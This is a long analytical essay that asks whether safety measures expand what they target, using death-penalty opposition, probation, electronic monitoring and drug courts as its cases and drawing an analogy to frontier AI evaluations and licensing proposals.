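# Safety Measures That Expand What They Target: Prison Reform and Frontier AI Evaluations

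## The claim and how to test it

A measure meant to limit a system can leave it larger than it would otherwise have been. Critics of American punishment have made this claim about opposition to the death penalty, lawsuits over prison conditions, alternatives to prison, and gun control. Bunk's *From Chain Gangs to the “Modern” Southern Prison*, a book excerpt on a history website, gives the plainest version: the people who tried to modernize and reform prisons in the American South expanded them in the process.

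A similar worry applies to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available. Developers and governments test these models for dangerous abilities, and a bad result can delay a release or lead the developer to block some uses. A good result may reassure a hospital or bank that had been holding back. If testing leads to more new use than it blocks, it has spread the technology it was meant to restrain. There seems to be no published work that directly compares prison reform with AI testing, so the parallel is an analogy that still needs checking.

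### How far American imprisonment rose

From the mid-1920s to the early 1970s, the share of Americans in state and federal prisons hardly changed, averaging about 110 per 100,000 residents, as the political scientist Marie Gottschalk recounts in *The Prison and the Gallows* (2006). In the 1960s the prison population shrank by about one percent a year. As late as 1973, a national commission under President Nixon recommended that the country stop building prisons for ten years.

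The US incarceration rate then rose from 161 per 100,000 residents in 1972 to 767 in 2007, more than four and a half times as high. These figures come from the standard assessment, *Rising Incarceration Rates* (2014), by the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies. They include people in prisons and in local jails, which hold people who are awaiting trial or serving short sentences. Western European democracies average around 100. *Mass Incarceration Trends* (Pearce, 2026), an overview from The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for less imprisonment, reports that American prisons and jails held 360,000 people in the early 1970s and hold nearly two million now.

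The boom itself is over, though most of what it added is still there. Mueller and Kluckow (2025), in *Prisoners in 2023*, the official count, put the rate at 360 sentenced prisoners per 100,000 residents at the end of 2023. That is 25% below 2013 and still more than three times the old average. (It leaves out jails, so it belongs next to the 110 and not next to the 767.)

Rising crime contributed virtually nothing to the growth of state imprisonment between 1980 and 2010, when the imprisonment rate for six main types of crime rose by 222%. The Council checked this with a decomposition by the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Allen Beck, who worked out how much of the growth came from changes in the number of crimes, arrests per crime, the share of arrests that led to prison, and time served. Arrests per crime also contributed virtually nothing. The findings on crime and arrests per crime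 exclude drug offences, because nobody has a reliable count of drug crimes. The growth came about equally from more arrests leading to prison and from longer stays. For every 100 drug arrests, states sent 2 people to prison in 1980 and 9 in 2010. The average time served for murder rose from 5.0 years in 1981 to 16.9 years in 2000.

Crime is still relevant. Violent crime doubled in the decade before the boom, and the National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) attributes the boom to an increasingly punitive politics that took shape while crime was rising. But crime also rose in most other Western countries from the 1960s on, and the Council notes that they did not respond with markedly harsher laws. An explanation of the boom therefore has to account for a long run of American political choices.

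### Gottschalk's four movements

Gottschalk takes an unusual approach to those choices by asking why so few people fought them. She grants that the usual explanations for mass imprisonment have merit. These include crime, public opinion, the war on drugs, the business interests behind prisons, changes in political culture, and politicians who ran on law and order. But she thinks they leave out why there was so little resistance, and in particular why liberal groups did not mobilize when American politics is full of interest groups.

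She answers that some of the groups one would expect to resist were helping, "often unwittingly". She follows four movements: the victims' movement, the women's movement, the prisoners' rights movement and the opponents of the death penalty. The women's movement of the 1970s and 1980s, for instance, demanded action on rape and domestic violence. Movements in other countries took up the same issues, but Gottschalk writes in *Not the Usual Suspects* (2006), a chapter of the book, that the demands had more far-reaching penal consequences in the United States. In another chapter, *The Power to Punish and Execute* (2006), she argues that the fight over capital punishment strengthened a conservative victims' movement that had little interest in limiting the state's power to punish. Meanwhile, the groups most likely to oppose executions focused on the courts.

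This thesis is easy to overstate. Gottschalk says that women's groups, prisoners' rights organizations and death-penalty opponents made the law-and-order crusade easier once political leaders had declared war on crime, but did not start it. She also gives a lot of weight to older institutions. Earlier crusades against vice and gangsters had left behind a larger FBI and a federal prison system, so by the 1970s calls to get tough on crime could lead to prison terms.

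One episode in the Council's history shows how a reform can serve people with opposite aims. In 1965 Congress passed the Law Enforcement Assistance Act, which paid for improvements to state and local police, courts and prisons. Some liberals backed it because they hoped more professional police would treat minorities fairly, while conservatives wanted police who could deal forcefully with urban unrest. Both groups got a federal role in local law enforcement, and that role outlasted the liberals' reasons for wanting it.

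In a review of *The Prison and the Gallows*, the historian Joseph Spillane (2007) divides Gottschalk's cases into movements that promoted policies conservatives could easily take over and movements that ceded political ground to conservatives. He accepts much of the argument but finds the story "slightly unidirectional", because it shows the state's power to punish growing steadily and leaves out retreats such as the collapse of alcohol prohibition, which also ended a harsh federal enforcement drive. The omission matters here because anyone who collects only the reforms that preceded growth will conclude that reform causes growth.

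### Evaluations, certifications and licences

The AI measures need some sorting too, because people often say "safety testing" when they mean quite different things.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and outside organizations and government institutes run others. An evaluation produces evidence, which affects a model's release only if somebody acts on it.

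A certification is a statement by an approved body that a product or developer meets a set standard. Unlike an evaluation, it requires a standard and a pass mark. A licence is official permission that a company must have to build, sell or use a product.

As of early December 2026, US laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written rules for handling dangerous abilities) and incident reporting. These duties are compulsory, but they are not a licensing system, because a developer that discloses and reports does not need anyone's approval to release a model.

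A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). By December Congress had three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would let the government block dangerous models and create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model.

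If the government does nothing, a developer can release its model under a blocking power but not under a licensing requirement.

It is also hard to say how voluntary the present arrangements are. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. So even without a licensing statute, a company may think it unwise to release a model before the federal government has signaled approval. For this comparison, that practical pressure probably matters more than whether the arrangements are legally voluntary.

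### Three things that can grow

When someone says that a reform "expanded the system", it helps to ask which part of the system grew.

A safety measure may expand its target, the thing it restricts. Lawsuits over prison conditions target prisons, so if a state responds by building more prisons, the target has grown. This is the paradox in its pure form. For AI, the target is the use of frontier models.

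A safety measure may increase the use of a substitute, which people turn to when the measure blocks its target. Efforts to reduce executions, for example, may lead to more sentences of life without parole, which means prison with no chance of release by a parole board. Similarly, if a licensing office rejected an AI model, people who wanted to use it might switch to one the rules don't cover.

A measure may instead expand the institutions that carry it out. Gun control targets guns, but gun laws could send more people to prison even while they work well against guns. The AI counterpart is growth in the testing and auditing industry, which does not by itself mean that the audited models are used more.

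These possibilities call for different evidence, and Gottschalk's thesis covers all of them. Prisoners' rights lawyers targeted the penal system itself. It supplied the alternative to execution for death penalty opponents, and women's groups wanted to use it for protection from violence. The prison boom therefore means something different for each movement. A women's group that helped put more rapists in prison got at least part of what it asked for, but a prisoners' rights group that ended up with more prisoners did not.

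### Net change against the counterfactual

Whichever part is in question, the test is the same:

net change in use = uses the measure brings in − uses the measure blocks

Both terms are differences from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. The measure "brings in" a use only if that use would not have occurred otherwise. A customer who would have bought anyway does not count, even if they waited for the test results before signing.

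Suppose that, with no safety measure, 100 companies would use a certain AI model a year from now. A safety evaluation leads the developer to refuse 10 of them, but the published results persuade 25 other companies to sign up. The model ends the year with 115 users, so the evaluation has expanded use by 25 − 10 = 15 companies.

However, an observer sees the number of users grow from 60 to 115, an increase of 55, of which the measure caused only 15. The other 40 would have come anyway. Observed growth can also understate a measure's effect, as two more invented cases show.

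| Case | Users before | A year later, without the measure | Blocked | Brought in | A year later, with the measure | Visible change | Net change from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing market, reassuring test | 60 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 115 | +55 | +15 |
| Growing market, test reassures nobody | 60 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | +30 | −10 |
| Shrinking market, reassuring test | 100 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 85 | −15 | +15 |

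In the middle row, use rises by half, from 60 to 90, but it would have risen more without the measure. A critic who saw only those two figures would wrongly blame the measure for the increase. In the bottom row, the measure expands use even though use falls, because it would have fallen further without the measure.

Frontier AI looks like the growing market in the table, so a rise in use after a safety test is very little evidence about the test's effect. The prison case provides slightly better evidence. Imprisonment had been flat for decades and was drifting down just before the boom, so the old trend cannot account for the growth. But many things changed in the 1970s, and the break in the trend does not show which of them caused it.

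The test is also harder to apply to ceding ground than to Spillane's other route. If a movement promoted a policy that conservatives took over, and the policy sent people to prison who would otherwise have stayed out, those people count as brought in. But a movement that fails to stop a prison boom has added no prisoners compared with a world in which the movement never existed, unless it crowded out a stronger opposition that would otherwise have formed and won. That is possible, and Gottschalk roughly suggests it in asking about the missing resistance, but it requires a guess about a group that never existed.

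The result depends on the unit counted. One ten-year sentence fills as many prison beds over time as ten one-year sentences, and one AI customer may send a thousand times as many requests as another. More use is also not the same as more harm. If the 10 blocked companies wanted help with break-ins and the 25 new ones want help with invoices, a net change of +15 is a good result.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers must approximate it. The Council's comparison with other Western countries is rough because those countries differ from the United States in their courts, elections and welfare systems as well as in their reform movements. A closer comparison would be between two American states with similar prisons and politics, only one of which came under a court order or changed its sentencing law. For AI, the equivalent would be two similar models, or two similar groups of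 customers, only one of which had the test results.

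## Death-penalty opposition and the growth of life without parole

The death penalty has declined, as its opponents intended, but critics fault them for the spread of its substitute, life without parole. American courts rarely imposed this sentence before 1972, and today every state except Alaska has it. Gottschalk argues that the campaign against execution helped bring this about. If so, a movement for milder punishment helped spread another very harsh sentence, which now falls on many people who were never at risk of execution.

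### The proposed chain

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to void the death-penalty laws then in force. Those laws gave juries almost no guidance on whom to sentence to death, and juries imposed the sentence so rarely that their choices looked arbitrary.

Some states then enacted life without parole because they feared having no ultimate punishment left. *Replacing Death with Life?* (Miao, 2020) lists Alabama, Illinois and Louisiana as states that did so in direct response to the ruling. More than 30 states also rewrote their death-penalty laws, and in 1976 the Court approved several of the new laws.

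At that point the two sides swapped positions. Prosecutors had wanted life without parole while they could not get executions. Now they preferred juries to worry that a murderer might get parole, because that made them more likely to choose death. Opponents of execution began to promote life without parole to give juries a safe alternative. They made the same case to legislators and the public, and polls helped them because support for the death penalty dropped considerably when pollsters offered life without parole as an option.

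In the last step, states extended the sentence to crimes such as burglary and drug trafficking, and it lost its connection with execution.

Much of this history comes from a 2006 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Seeds points out in *Disaggregating LWOP* that the note relied on interviews and press reports about Alabama, Texas and perhaps one or two other states. Later writers repeated the note's account until it sounded like an explanation for the whole country.

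### The figures

In *A Matter of Life*, a Sentencing Project report, Nellis and Barry (2025) counted 56,245 people serving life without parole in 2024, a record and 68% more than the 33,541 in 2003. About two thirds of the increase came before 2012. The number grew only 1.2% from 2020 to 2024, but the total prison population fell by 13%.

People convicted of homicide make up about 56% of those serving life without parole, according to The Marshall Project's *How the U.S. Turned Away From the Death Penalty*. The other 44%, or roughly 25,000 people, committed offences such as robbery, burglary and drug crimes, often under laws that lengthen sentences for repeat offenders. Under current Supreme Court rulings, none of those offences could lead to a death sentence.

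Death sentences, by contrast, fell from more than 300 a year in the 1990s to 31 in 2016 and 39 in 2017, according to *The State of the Death Penalty* (Desai and Garrett, 2019). The paper also reports fewer than 50 executions a year from 2011 on.

Comparing 39 death sentences in one year with the 56,245 prisoners serving life without parole would be misleading, because those prisoners were sentenced over decades. Miao gives yearly figures for a few states. Courts imposed about 17 sentences of life without parole for every death sentence in Pennsylvania, and about 25 in Florida.

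Replacing death sentences with life without parole can explain at most 28% of the growth in the number of people serving life without parole from 2003 to 2024. That number rose by about 22,700. If courts had imposed 300 fewer death sentences each year than in the 1990s, and every one of those defendants had received life without parole instead, that would have added 6,300 people over the 21 years. The real share must be lower, because courts continued to impose some death sentences and part of the decline in death sentences came from a fall in murders.

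Those 6,300 people would also be the campaign's successes, since they would have been in prison anyway, on death row. The complaint can only be about the other 72% or more, many of whom might otherwise have had a chance of parole.

### Why campaigners accepted it

Miao interviewed 54 legislators, lawyers and campaigners in 2014 and 2015. Most of the death-penalty opponents among them had doubts about life without parole, and most knew they were accepting it in exchange for ending the death penalty. They said they did so mainly because it costs less than the death penalty, leaves time to discover a wrongful conviction, and makes it politically safer for politicians to vote for repeal.

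The last reason seems to have mattered most. A Kansas advocate said a repeal bill would lose supporters with law enforcement backgrounds if it didn't include life without parole. A leader of Maryland's successful repeal campaign said the organization never formally endorsed life without parole, but thought it unrealistic to fight both punishments at once. In Connecticut, a campaign leader said a small minority of the movement rejected both punishments, and the organizers kept them out of the discussions.

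A few interviewees denied any connection between death-penalty opposition and the growth of life without parole. One Californian blamed the growth on three-strikes laws, which impose very long terms for a third offence, and said that campaigners had at most publicized a sentence that already existed.

Miao also found that campaigners generally assumed one life sentence would replace one execution, and rarely considered that the new sentence might be given to people who would never have faced execution. This is fairly good evidence that campaigners made life without parole more respectable, but much weaker evidence of how many people received the sentence as a result. We can't tell from a campaigner's memory of a deal how legislators would have voted without it.

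### What the bargain bought

The trade is hard to defend because it appears to have saved few lives. According to the summary of the Harvard note in *Life-Without-Parole Statutes' Effect on Death Penalty* (Whisner, 2006), life-without-parole laws affected the number of death sentences but had very little effect on the number of executions. Many of the people who got life without parole might have escaped execution anyway, through the jury, an appeal or a pardon. The number of people receiving the sentence also rose dramatically, and some of them would once have been eligible for parole after, say, 40 years.

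Desai and Garrett used state data from 1979 to 2016 to test how life without parole affected death sentences. States adopted it in different years, so the study could compare changes in death sentencing while controlling for lasting differences between states. The laws were associated with fewer death sentences, but the effect was small and inconsistent. Creating a state office to defend people in capital trials had more than twice the effect. That is awkward for the campaign's strategy, because defence lawyers can be better funded without anyone having to accept a new punishment.

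Until 2005, people convicted of capital murder in Texas received either a death sentence or life with the possibility of parole after 40 years. Opponents of the death penalty campaigned for life without parole as an option, and the state's association of prosecutors testified against it, calling it too lenient. The campaign succeeded in 2005, when a new law replaced life with the possibility of parole with life without parole for adults.

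Death sentences in Texas began falling before the law existed, from 37 in 2002 to 11 in 2006. From then until 2014 they stayed between 8 and 14 a year. Sentences of life without parole rose from 3 in 2006 to 101 in 2012. The simplest reading is that most of the people who received life without parole would otherwise have received the 40-year sentence, so the law made their punishment harsher. However, as Miao notes, death sentences might have climbed again without the new option.

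It is less obvious how much harsher the 2005 law made sentences. Even under the old rules, the first people sentenced under the new law would not have seen a parole board until about 2045, so the change has so far kept almost nobody in prison who would otherwise be out. Its effect on the size of the prison population is mostly still to come, and a later legislature could undo the change.

### "Death is different"

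The campaign may also have affected life without parole through the courts. Lawyers in capital cases have long argued that death differs in kind from every other punishment and therefore needs special safeguards. The Supreme Court agreed. In 1976, for instance, it struck down laws that made death mandatory for certain crimes, and held that judges and juries must be able to consider the defendant's character and history before imposing a death sentence.

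In their article on *Miller v. Alabama*, law professors Steiker and Steiker warn that if death is argued to be uniquely severe, judges can treat every prison term as ordinary and let it stand. The Supreme Court barred the execution of juveniles, of people with intellectual disabilities and of people whose crime was raping a child. But it upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who tried to steal three golf clubs, and life without parole for a first-time offender caught with a large amount of cocaine.

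The difference also affects who gets a lawyer. One of Miao's interviewees explained that Florida gives prisoners on death row a public defender for appeals, while those serving life without parole must pay for a lawyer themselves. After President Biden commuted 37 federal death sentences in December 2024, two of the prisoners, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, went to court to block their commutations. Both say they are innocent, and they argued that leaving death row would weaken their appeals, The Marshall Project reports.

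The Steikers also make the opposite case, that capital cases bring problems such as wrongful convictions to judges' attention and give courts practice with protective rules that can later apply more widely. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the Court barred life without parole for juveniles who had not committed homicide. It borrowed its method from death-penalty cases and compared the sentence to death, because both take away all hope of freedom. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Court barred mandatory life without parole for juveniles even in murder cases.

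These rulings had practical effects. Nellis and Barry report that in Louisiana, after legal reforms, hundreds of people who had committed their crimes as minors were resentenced with the possibility of parole. But both decisions relied partly on the immaturity of juveniles, so courts can easily reject similar challenges from adults.

The first argument also has a gap, because it assumes that judges would have looked harder at long prison terms if they had not treated death as special. The Steikers themselves describe American courts as extraordinarily deferential to the states on punishment, and say that capital lawyers needed the "death is different" principle to get around that deference. The principle may have shielded life without parole from review, or judges might have left it alone in any case.

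### Florida

Florida is the best place to test the full causal chain from death-penalty opposition to the growth of life without parole. It was the first state to bring back capital punishment after *Furman*, and it holds 10,915 people serving life without parole, more than twice as many as any other state. Seeds reviewed governors' papers, bill files and dozens of hours of recorded legislative debate from 1972 to 1995, and nearly every step in the chain fails against that evidence.

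Florida's legislators considered life without parole in 1972, as the standard story predicts. The attorney general, Robert Shevin, wanted it for every life sentence. At the time, people serving life in Florida spent less than ten years in prison on average. The prison department opposed the idea, and its head, Louis Wainwright, warned that prisoners with no hope would escape, take hostages and attack staff, and that the state would replace death row with "LIFE ROW". Guards and prisoners testified that they feared for their safety. The legislature rejected life without parole and chose life with the possibility of parole after 25 years.

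The main change came in 1983 and had little to do with the death penalty. Florida's prisons were overcrowded, and people with similar records were serving very different terms for similar crimes. A task force that wanted fewer prisoners recommended sentencing guidelines and an end to parole. The legislature abolished parole for all noncapital crimes committed after October 1, 1983, and compensated by expanding "gain time", which shortened sentences for good behaviour.

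But an existing regulation barred people serving life from earning gain time unless the governor converted their sentence to a fixed number of years. Without parole or gain time, their only way out was clemency from the governor, which became rare over the next few years. In 1988 the legislature repealed the rule that governors should review the cases of well-behaved lifers after ten years. An ordinary life sentence had become life without parole, and Seeds finds little sign that legislators had foreseen this.

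Tough-on-crime politics then widened the use of life without parole. In 1988 Florida passed a law that let prosecutors seek mandatory terms, including life, for a much broader group of repeat offenders. After a prisoner on early release killed two police officers that year, legislators wrote the words "without parole" into the law on murdering police. In 1990 they did the same for trafficking at least 150 kilograms of cocaine, although life sentences for drug crimes already excluded parole. The governor had wanted the death penalty for some traffickers, but the legislators knew the courts would not allow it.

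By then, a person convicted of capital murder in Florida could be eligible for parole after 25 years, but a person serving life for a lesser crime could not. One state senator complained that defendants were "pleading up", admitting to a more serious crime to get parole. In 1994 two conservative supporters of the death penalty sponsored a bill that made life without parole the alternative to death for all capital murder. It passed with little controversy. In 1995 the legislature extended the rule to the last remaining capital crime, the sexual battery of a child.

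Florida applied life without parole to lesser crimes first and to capital murder last, and opponents of execution were not decisive at either stage. This reverses the standard account, in which the sentence starts as a substitute for execution and spreads to lesser crimes. The 1983 law is still a striking example of a reform that made punishment harsher, but the reformers behind it wanted consistent sentences and emptier prisons.

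*Furman* did change sentencing in Florida, where legislators read the ruling as an order to reserve death for fewer crimes. They moved kidnapping and most rapes into a new category, the "life felony", with a minimum of 30 years. Within about a decade, those crimes could bring life without parole. Between 1983 and 1995, more than 20% of the people who entered Florida's prisons on that sentence had committed kidnapping or rape. The lawyers who won *Furman* bear some responsibility for this, but it is remote, because the 30-year minimum became life without parole only after a further decision to abolish parole.

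Evidence from one state cannot settle whether the usual account is right. Seeds accepts that Alabama fits that account better, but he thinks Louisiana and Pennsylvania developed similarly to Florida.

### How much of the growth belongs to the campaign

Nobody has measured how much opposition to the death penalty contributed to the growth of life without parole, though the state figures give a rough sense of scale. Ashley Nellis, who has studied life sentences for more than 15 years, told The Marshall Project that the decline of the death penalty does not by itself explain the growth of life sentences.

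The campaign is most clearly responsible for life-without-parole sentences in states where it asked for the law. New Mexico replaced its death penalty with life without parole in 2009, and five people there were serving the sentence in 2024. Texas had 1,562, all added since 2005, or about 7% of the national increase since 2003. The campaign was not solely responsible for the Texas law, however. After the Supreme Court outlawed the execution of juveniles in 2005, some Texans who had opposed life without parole came to support it because young murderers would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

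Alabama, Illinois and Louisiana, which adopted life without parole in direct response to *Furman*, held about 7,000 people serving that sentence in 2024, an eighth of the national total. Opponents of the death penalty won *Furman*, but prosecutors and law-and-order legislators pushed the new sentence through. Miao reports that Gottschalk herself doubts abolitionists could have done much to stop them. Illinois and Louisiana also abolished parole, and in Florida that was enough to create life without parole even though the death penalty played no part.

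The campaign against the death penalty contributed little to life without parole in other jurisdictions that use that sentence heavily. Florida has almost a fifth of the national total. Michigan, with 3,551 people serving life without parole, abolished the death penalty long before it introduced the sentence. The federal system, with 3,084, abolished parole for everyone.

A reasonable guess is that the laws campaigners asked for account for a tenth of the growth in life without parole since 2003, though this depends heavily on Texas. An estimate of half would be hard to defend because about 44% of the people serving the sentence did not commit homicide. One would have to attribute nearly all the murder cases to the campaign, including those in Florida and Michigan, or show that its support for the sentence in murder cases caused the spread to other crimes. In Florida, at least, the sentence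 spread from other crimes to murder.

The largest unknown is what would have happened if opponents of execution had also fought life without parole. They might have lost on both, and the repeal campaigns in New Mexico and Connecticut might have failed, but they might also have stopped some life-without-parole laws. Prison officials, guards and prisoners defeated life without parole in Florida in 1972. When the bill came back in 1994, the prison department raised some logistical concerns but did not oppose it.

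## Alternatives to prison that reached new people

Opponents of execution accepted life without parole in exchange for ending executions. Probation, community service and electronic monitoring involve a similar trade, with a milder punishment accepted in place of prison. Probation, in which a person serves a sentence at home and reports to an officer, is by far the largest of these alternatives. The number of American adults on probation grew from 1.1 million in 1980 to 4.3 million in 2007, according to *Ending Mass Probation* (Phelps, 2018). The prison population also grew over those years, which would be surprising if probation was replacing prison.

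Criminologists often explain this by net-widening, in which officials take a milder measure meant to replace a harsher one and apply it to people who would have faced neither.

### Where the new people come from

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the idea in *The Punitive City* (1979), an essay on British and American programmes that were supposed to keep offenders out of institutions. Police officers who caught a teenager breaking the law used to have two options. They could let the teenager go, as they usually did, or start formal proceedings. Diversion programmes gave them a third option, and they could use it for teenagers they would otherwise have released. (Staged access to an AI model raises a similar question, because a limited release can replace either a full release or no release at all.)

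Cohen called this "widening the net". He used "thinning the mesh" for a related effect, in which people already in the system get heavier treatment than before, such as a supervised programme instead of a fine.

This can happen without bad motives. A judge may be reluctant to send a difficult child to a reformatory but uneasy about doing nothing. A programme that looks humane offers another option, so the better its reputation, the more children it receives. Those children must then follow new rules, and Cohen notes that a juvenile could end up in custody for missing a therapy group.

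His figures come from other people's evaluations. In an English study, only half of the offenders given community service would otherwise have gone into custody. In a survey of 11 diversion projects in California, 51% of clients were diverted from the justice system, and the rest were processed more than they would have been without the projects. These results are mixed, since about half of the people in each case got a real alternative.

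Austin and Krisberg (1981), in *Wider, Stronger, and Different Nets*, extended the argument to six reform movements and blamed the organizations that carried out the reforms. Some agencies turned informal practices into formal programmes. Others got around reforms by changing labels. For example, when reformers tried to end the detention of young people for "status offences" (acts that are offences only because of the person's age), officials reclassified some of them as delinquents and detained them anyway. Austin and Krisberg also criticized fixed sentences, which left overcrowded prisons unable to reduce their numbers through parole. Florida had a similar problem after 1983.

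Cohen later attributed much of the growth to professionals who test and assess people. They create new categories and then find people to fill them, as Ewick recounts in *Criminal Sentencing Revisited*.

### The break-even point

Net-widening always puts more people under some form of control. It also increases the number of prisoners if the programme later sends more people to prison than it keeps out.

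Suppose a programme takes 100 people, of whom 40 would otherwise be in prison and 60 would be under no supervision. If 30 of the 100 later go to prison for breaking the programme's rules, the prison population is 10 lower than it would have been. If 50 do, it is 10 higher. Either way, the penal system controls 100 people instead of 40.

This arithmetic assumes that all prison terms are equally long. Without that assumption, the sum is:

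change in prison population = (people imprisoned for violations × relative length of their terms) − people kept out of prison

"Relative length" compares the violators' terms with the terms the programme avoided. The table shows how much relative length matters when the programme keeps 40 people out of prison.

| People imprisoned for violations | Relative length of their terms | Change in prison population |
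|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | −10 |
| 50 | 1 | +10 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −15 |
| 30 | 1.5 | +5 |

People who violate probation or parole do seem to serve shorter terms than other prisoners. In 2023, they made up 40% of admissions to state prisons, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration*, which draws on data from all 50 states. But they made up only a fifth of the people in prison on any given day. If those shares are stable, violators stay less than half as long as other prisoners. However, the other prisoners include murderers, whom no judge would have put on probation, so the gap between violators and the people whom probation diverts from prison must be smaller.

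The sum also leaves out returns to prison after release. Many people leave prison on parole and can be sent back for breaking its rules, so keeping one person out may prevent more than one prison term.

The break-even point varies widely between states. About 16.6% of people who started probation in Idaho in 2018 went to prison within a year, compared with 1.6% in Minnesota, according to the Cobb County Courier's *The never-ending sentence*. Assuming equal prison terms and counting only the first year, probation would reduce imprisonment in Idaho only if at least 17 of every 100 people on it would otherwise have been in prison, compared with 2 of every 100 in Minnesota. Some of the difference may come from how the states collect data.

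### Probation in the American states

The sociologist Michelle Phelps compared the growth of each state's probation rate with changes in its imprisonment rate in the following years. On average the two rose together, which is consistent with net-widening. But some states showed no relationship, and in others, faster growth in probation was followed by slower growth in imprisonment.

Phelps attributes the difference to two things, which correspond to the two main numbers in the example. Probation adds less to imprisonment when more of the people on it have committed felonies, since they are the ones who might otherwise have gone to prison, and when officials imprison fewer people for violations.

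The first condition was often not met. From 1981 to 2007, only about half of the people on probation were serving it for a felony. The others had committed misdemeanours, which rarely lead to state prison, so at least half of probation was probably not replacing a state prison term. The second condition was also hard to meet. People on probation typically have 10 to 20 rules to follow, including curfews, drug tests and fees, and Phelps reports that defendants often say they would prefer a short stay behind bars to a longer period of probation.

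The average link between probation and imprisonment rates probably overstates probation's effect. Phelps traces much of the growth in probation to a rise in criminal convictions, which also sent more people to prison. The two rates would have risen together even if probation had no effect on imprisonment.

In an earlier paper, *Mass Probation* (2014), Phelps also found that Minnesota and Washington had kept imprisonment low while putting very large numbers of people on probation. She suggests that because legislators and officials there kept tight control over prison numbers, probation absorbed much of the pressure to punish. But seemingly similar states kept both imprisonment and probation low, so it is unclear why these two needed so much probation.

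Violations also cannot explain most of the prison boom. Phelps and colleagues used national surveys of prisoners from 1979 to 2016 to count people imprisoned only for breaking the rules of probation or parole. Their share stayed at about 11% to 14%, as The Society Pages reports. (The CSG Justice Center's figure of a fifth is higher partly because it includes violators who committed new crimes.) Because the share was roughly constant while the prison population grew, rule-breakers account for about an eighth of the growth. Even an eighth overstates probation's net effect, because it includes parole and does not subtract the people whom probation kept out of prison.

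### Community sanctions in Europe

European governments promoted probation and community service partly to reduce their prison populations. *Have community sanctions and measures widened the net of the European criminal justice systems?* (Aebi, Delgrande and Marguet, 2015) followed 29 countries from 1990 to 2010 to see whether this had worked. The number of people serving community sanctions rose in almost all of them, and so did the number of prisoners. Crime trends could not explain the increases. By 2010, 17 of the countries had more people on probation than in prison, according to a summary by CEP, the Confederation of European Probation.

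The study also added up the prisoners and probationers in each country. If every person on probation had been diverted from prison, that total would equal the prison population without probation. In some countries the total was so high that the researchers thought net-widening was undeniable.

This is a good argument that community sanctions reached new people, but a weaker one that they failed to hold down prison numbers, which might have risen faster without them. A government that wanted more punishment of every kind would have produced the same pattern.

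Community sentences in England and Wales fell by more than 20,000 between 2010 and 2014. The prison population stayed roughly level, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Community sentences won't solve Europe's prison problem*. This is rough evidence that community sentences had not been keeping large numbers of people out of prison, because the prison population should then have risen. Latvia was the only country in the study where community sentences grew while the prison population fell over the full 14 years, and it still had one of the highest imprisonment rates in Europe.

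Newer data look similar. McNeill, Boone and Carr (2025), in *Probation and Parole in Europe*, report 1.33 million people under supervision in 30 jurisdictions at the end of January 2023, or 164 per 100,000 residents. Most countries with many people on probation also have moderate or high prison populations. Italy and Northern Ireland are exceptions, with relatively high probation rates and relatively low imprisonment rates. Finland has low rates of both, so it avoided a large prison population without putting large numbers of people on probation instead.

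### Electronic monitoring

Electronic monitoring, usually by an ankle bracelet that tracks a person's location, has grown much faster than probation. In *People on Electronic Monitoring* (2024), a Vera Institute of Justice report, Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler estimate that American courts and corrections agencies had 150,700 adults on monitors in 2021, up from about 53,000 in 2005.

The number of people in prisons and jails fell by 16% over that period, so monitoring may have replaced some detention. But Zhang and colleagues found that many places do not use it to reduce their jail populations. People on monitors can also be jailed for a late payment or a flat battery. The number of monitors does not show how many of the people wearing them would otherwise have been locked up.

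The evidence of net-widening is clearer in immigration enforcement, a civil system that uses the same devices. In November 2022, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement held about 30,000 people in detention, down from 55,238 in August 2019, and had more than 340,000 on monitoring, including phone apps. Returning to the 2019 level would have meant detaining another 25,000 people, or about 7% of those on monitoring. Without monitoring, more than nine in ten of the people monitored would still have been out of detention, unless the agency had expanded detention far beyond its 2019 level.

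### Drug courts

In a drug court, a judge supervises a defendant's addiction treatment in place of prosecution or imprisonment. Marlowe (2022) argues in *Drug Courts* that these courts significantly reduce reoffending and drug use and save taxpayers money. He also stresses that they need to choose the right participants.

Drug courts have a less impressive effect on imprisonment. A meta-analysis of adult drug courts found that they cut the share of defendants locked up for the original offence from 50% to 42% for jail and to 38% for prison. But they did not significantly reduce the average time defendants spent behind bars, probably because participants who failed the programme got long sentences that cancelled out the time saved by those who succeeded. The last row of the table shows this case, where violators serve longer terms than the programme avoids.

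These evaluations may also miss some net-widening. They can compare defendants in drug courts with similar defendants elsewhere, but if police make more arrests because treatment is now available, the comparison would not count those extra arrests as a harm.

### Where alternatives reduced imprisonment

Michigan seems to have done better by changing who went on probation. Its Community Corrections Act of 1988 gave local authorities a financial reason to sentence felons to probation. Phelps reports that by 2010 the rate at which new felonies led to prison had fallen by 40%. Michigan's money was for felony cases, where prison was a real possibility, while many diversion programmes took minor or first-time offenders, who were unlikely to be locked up anyway.

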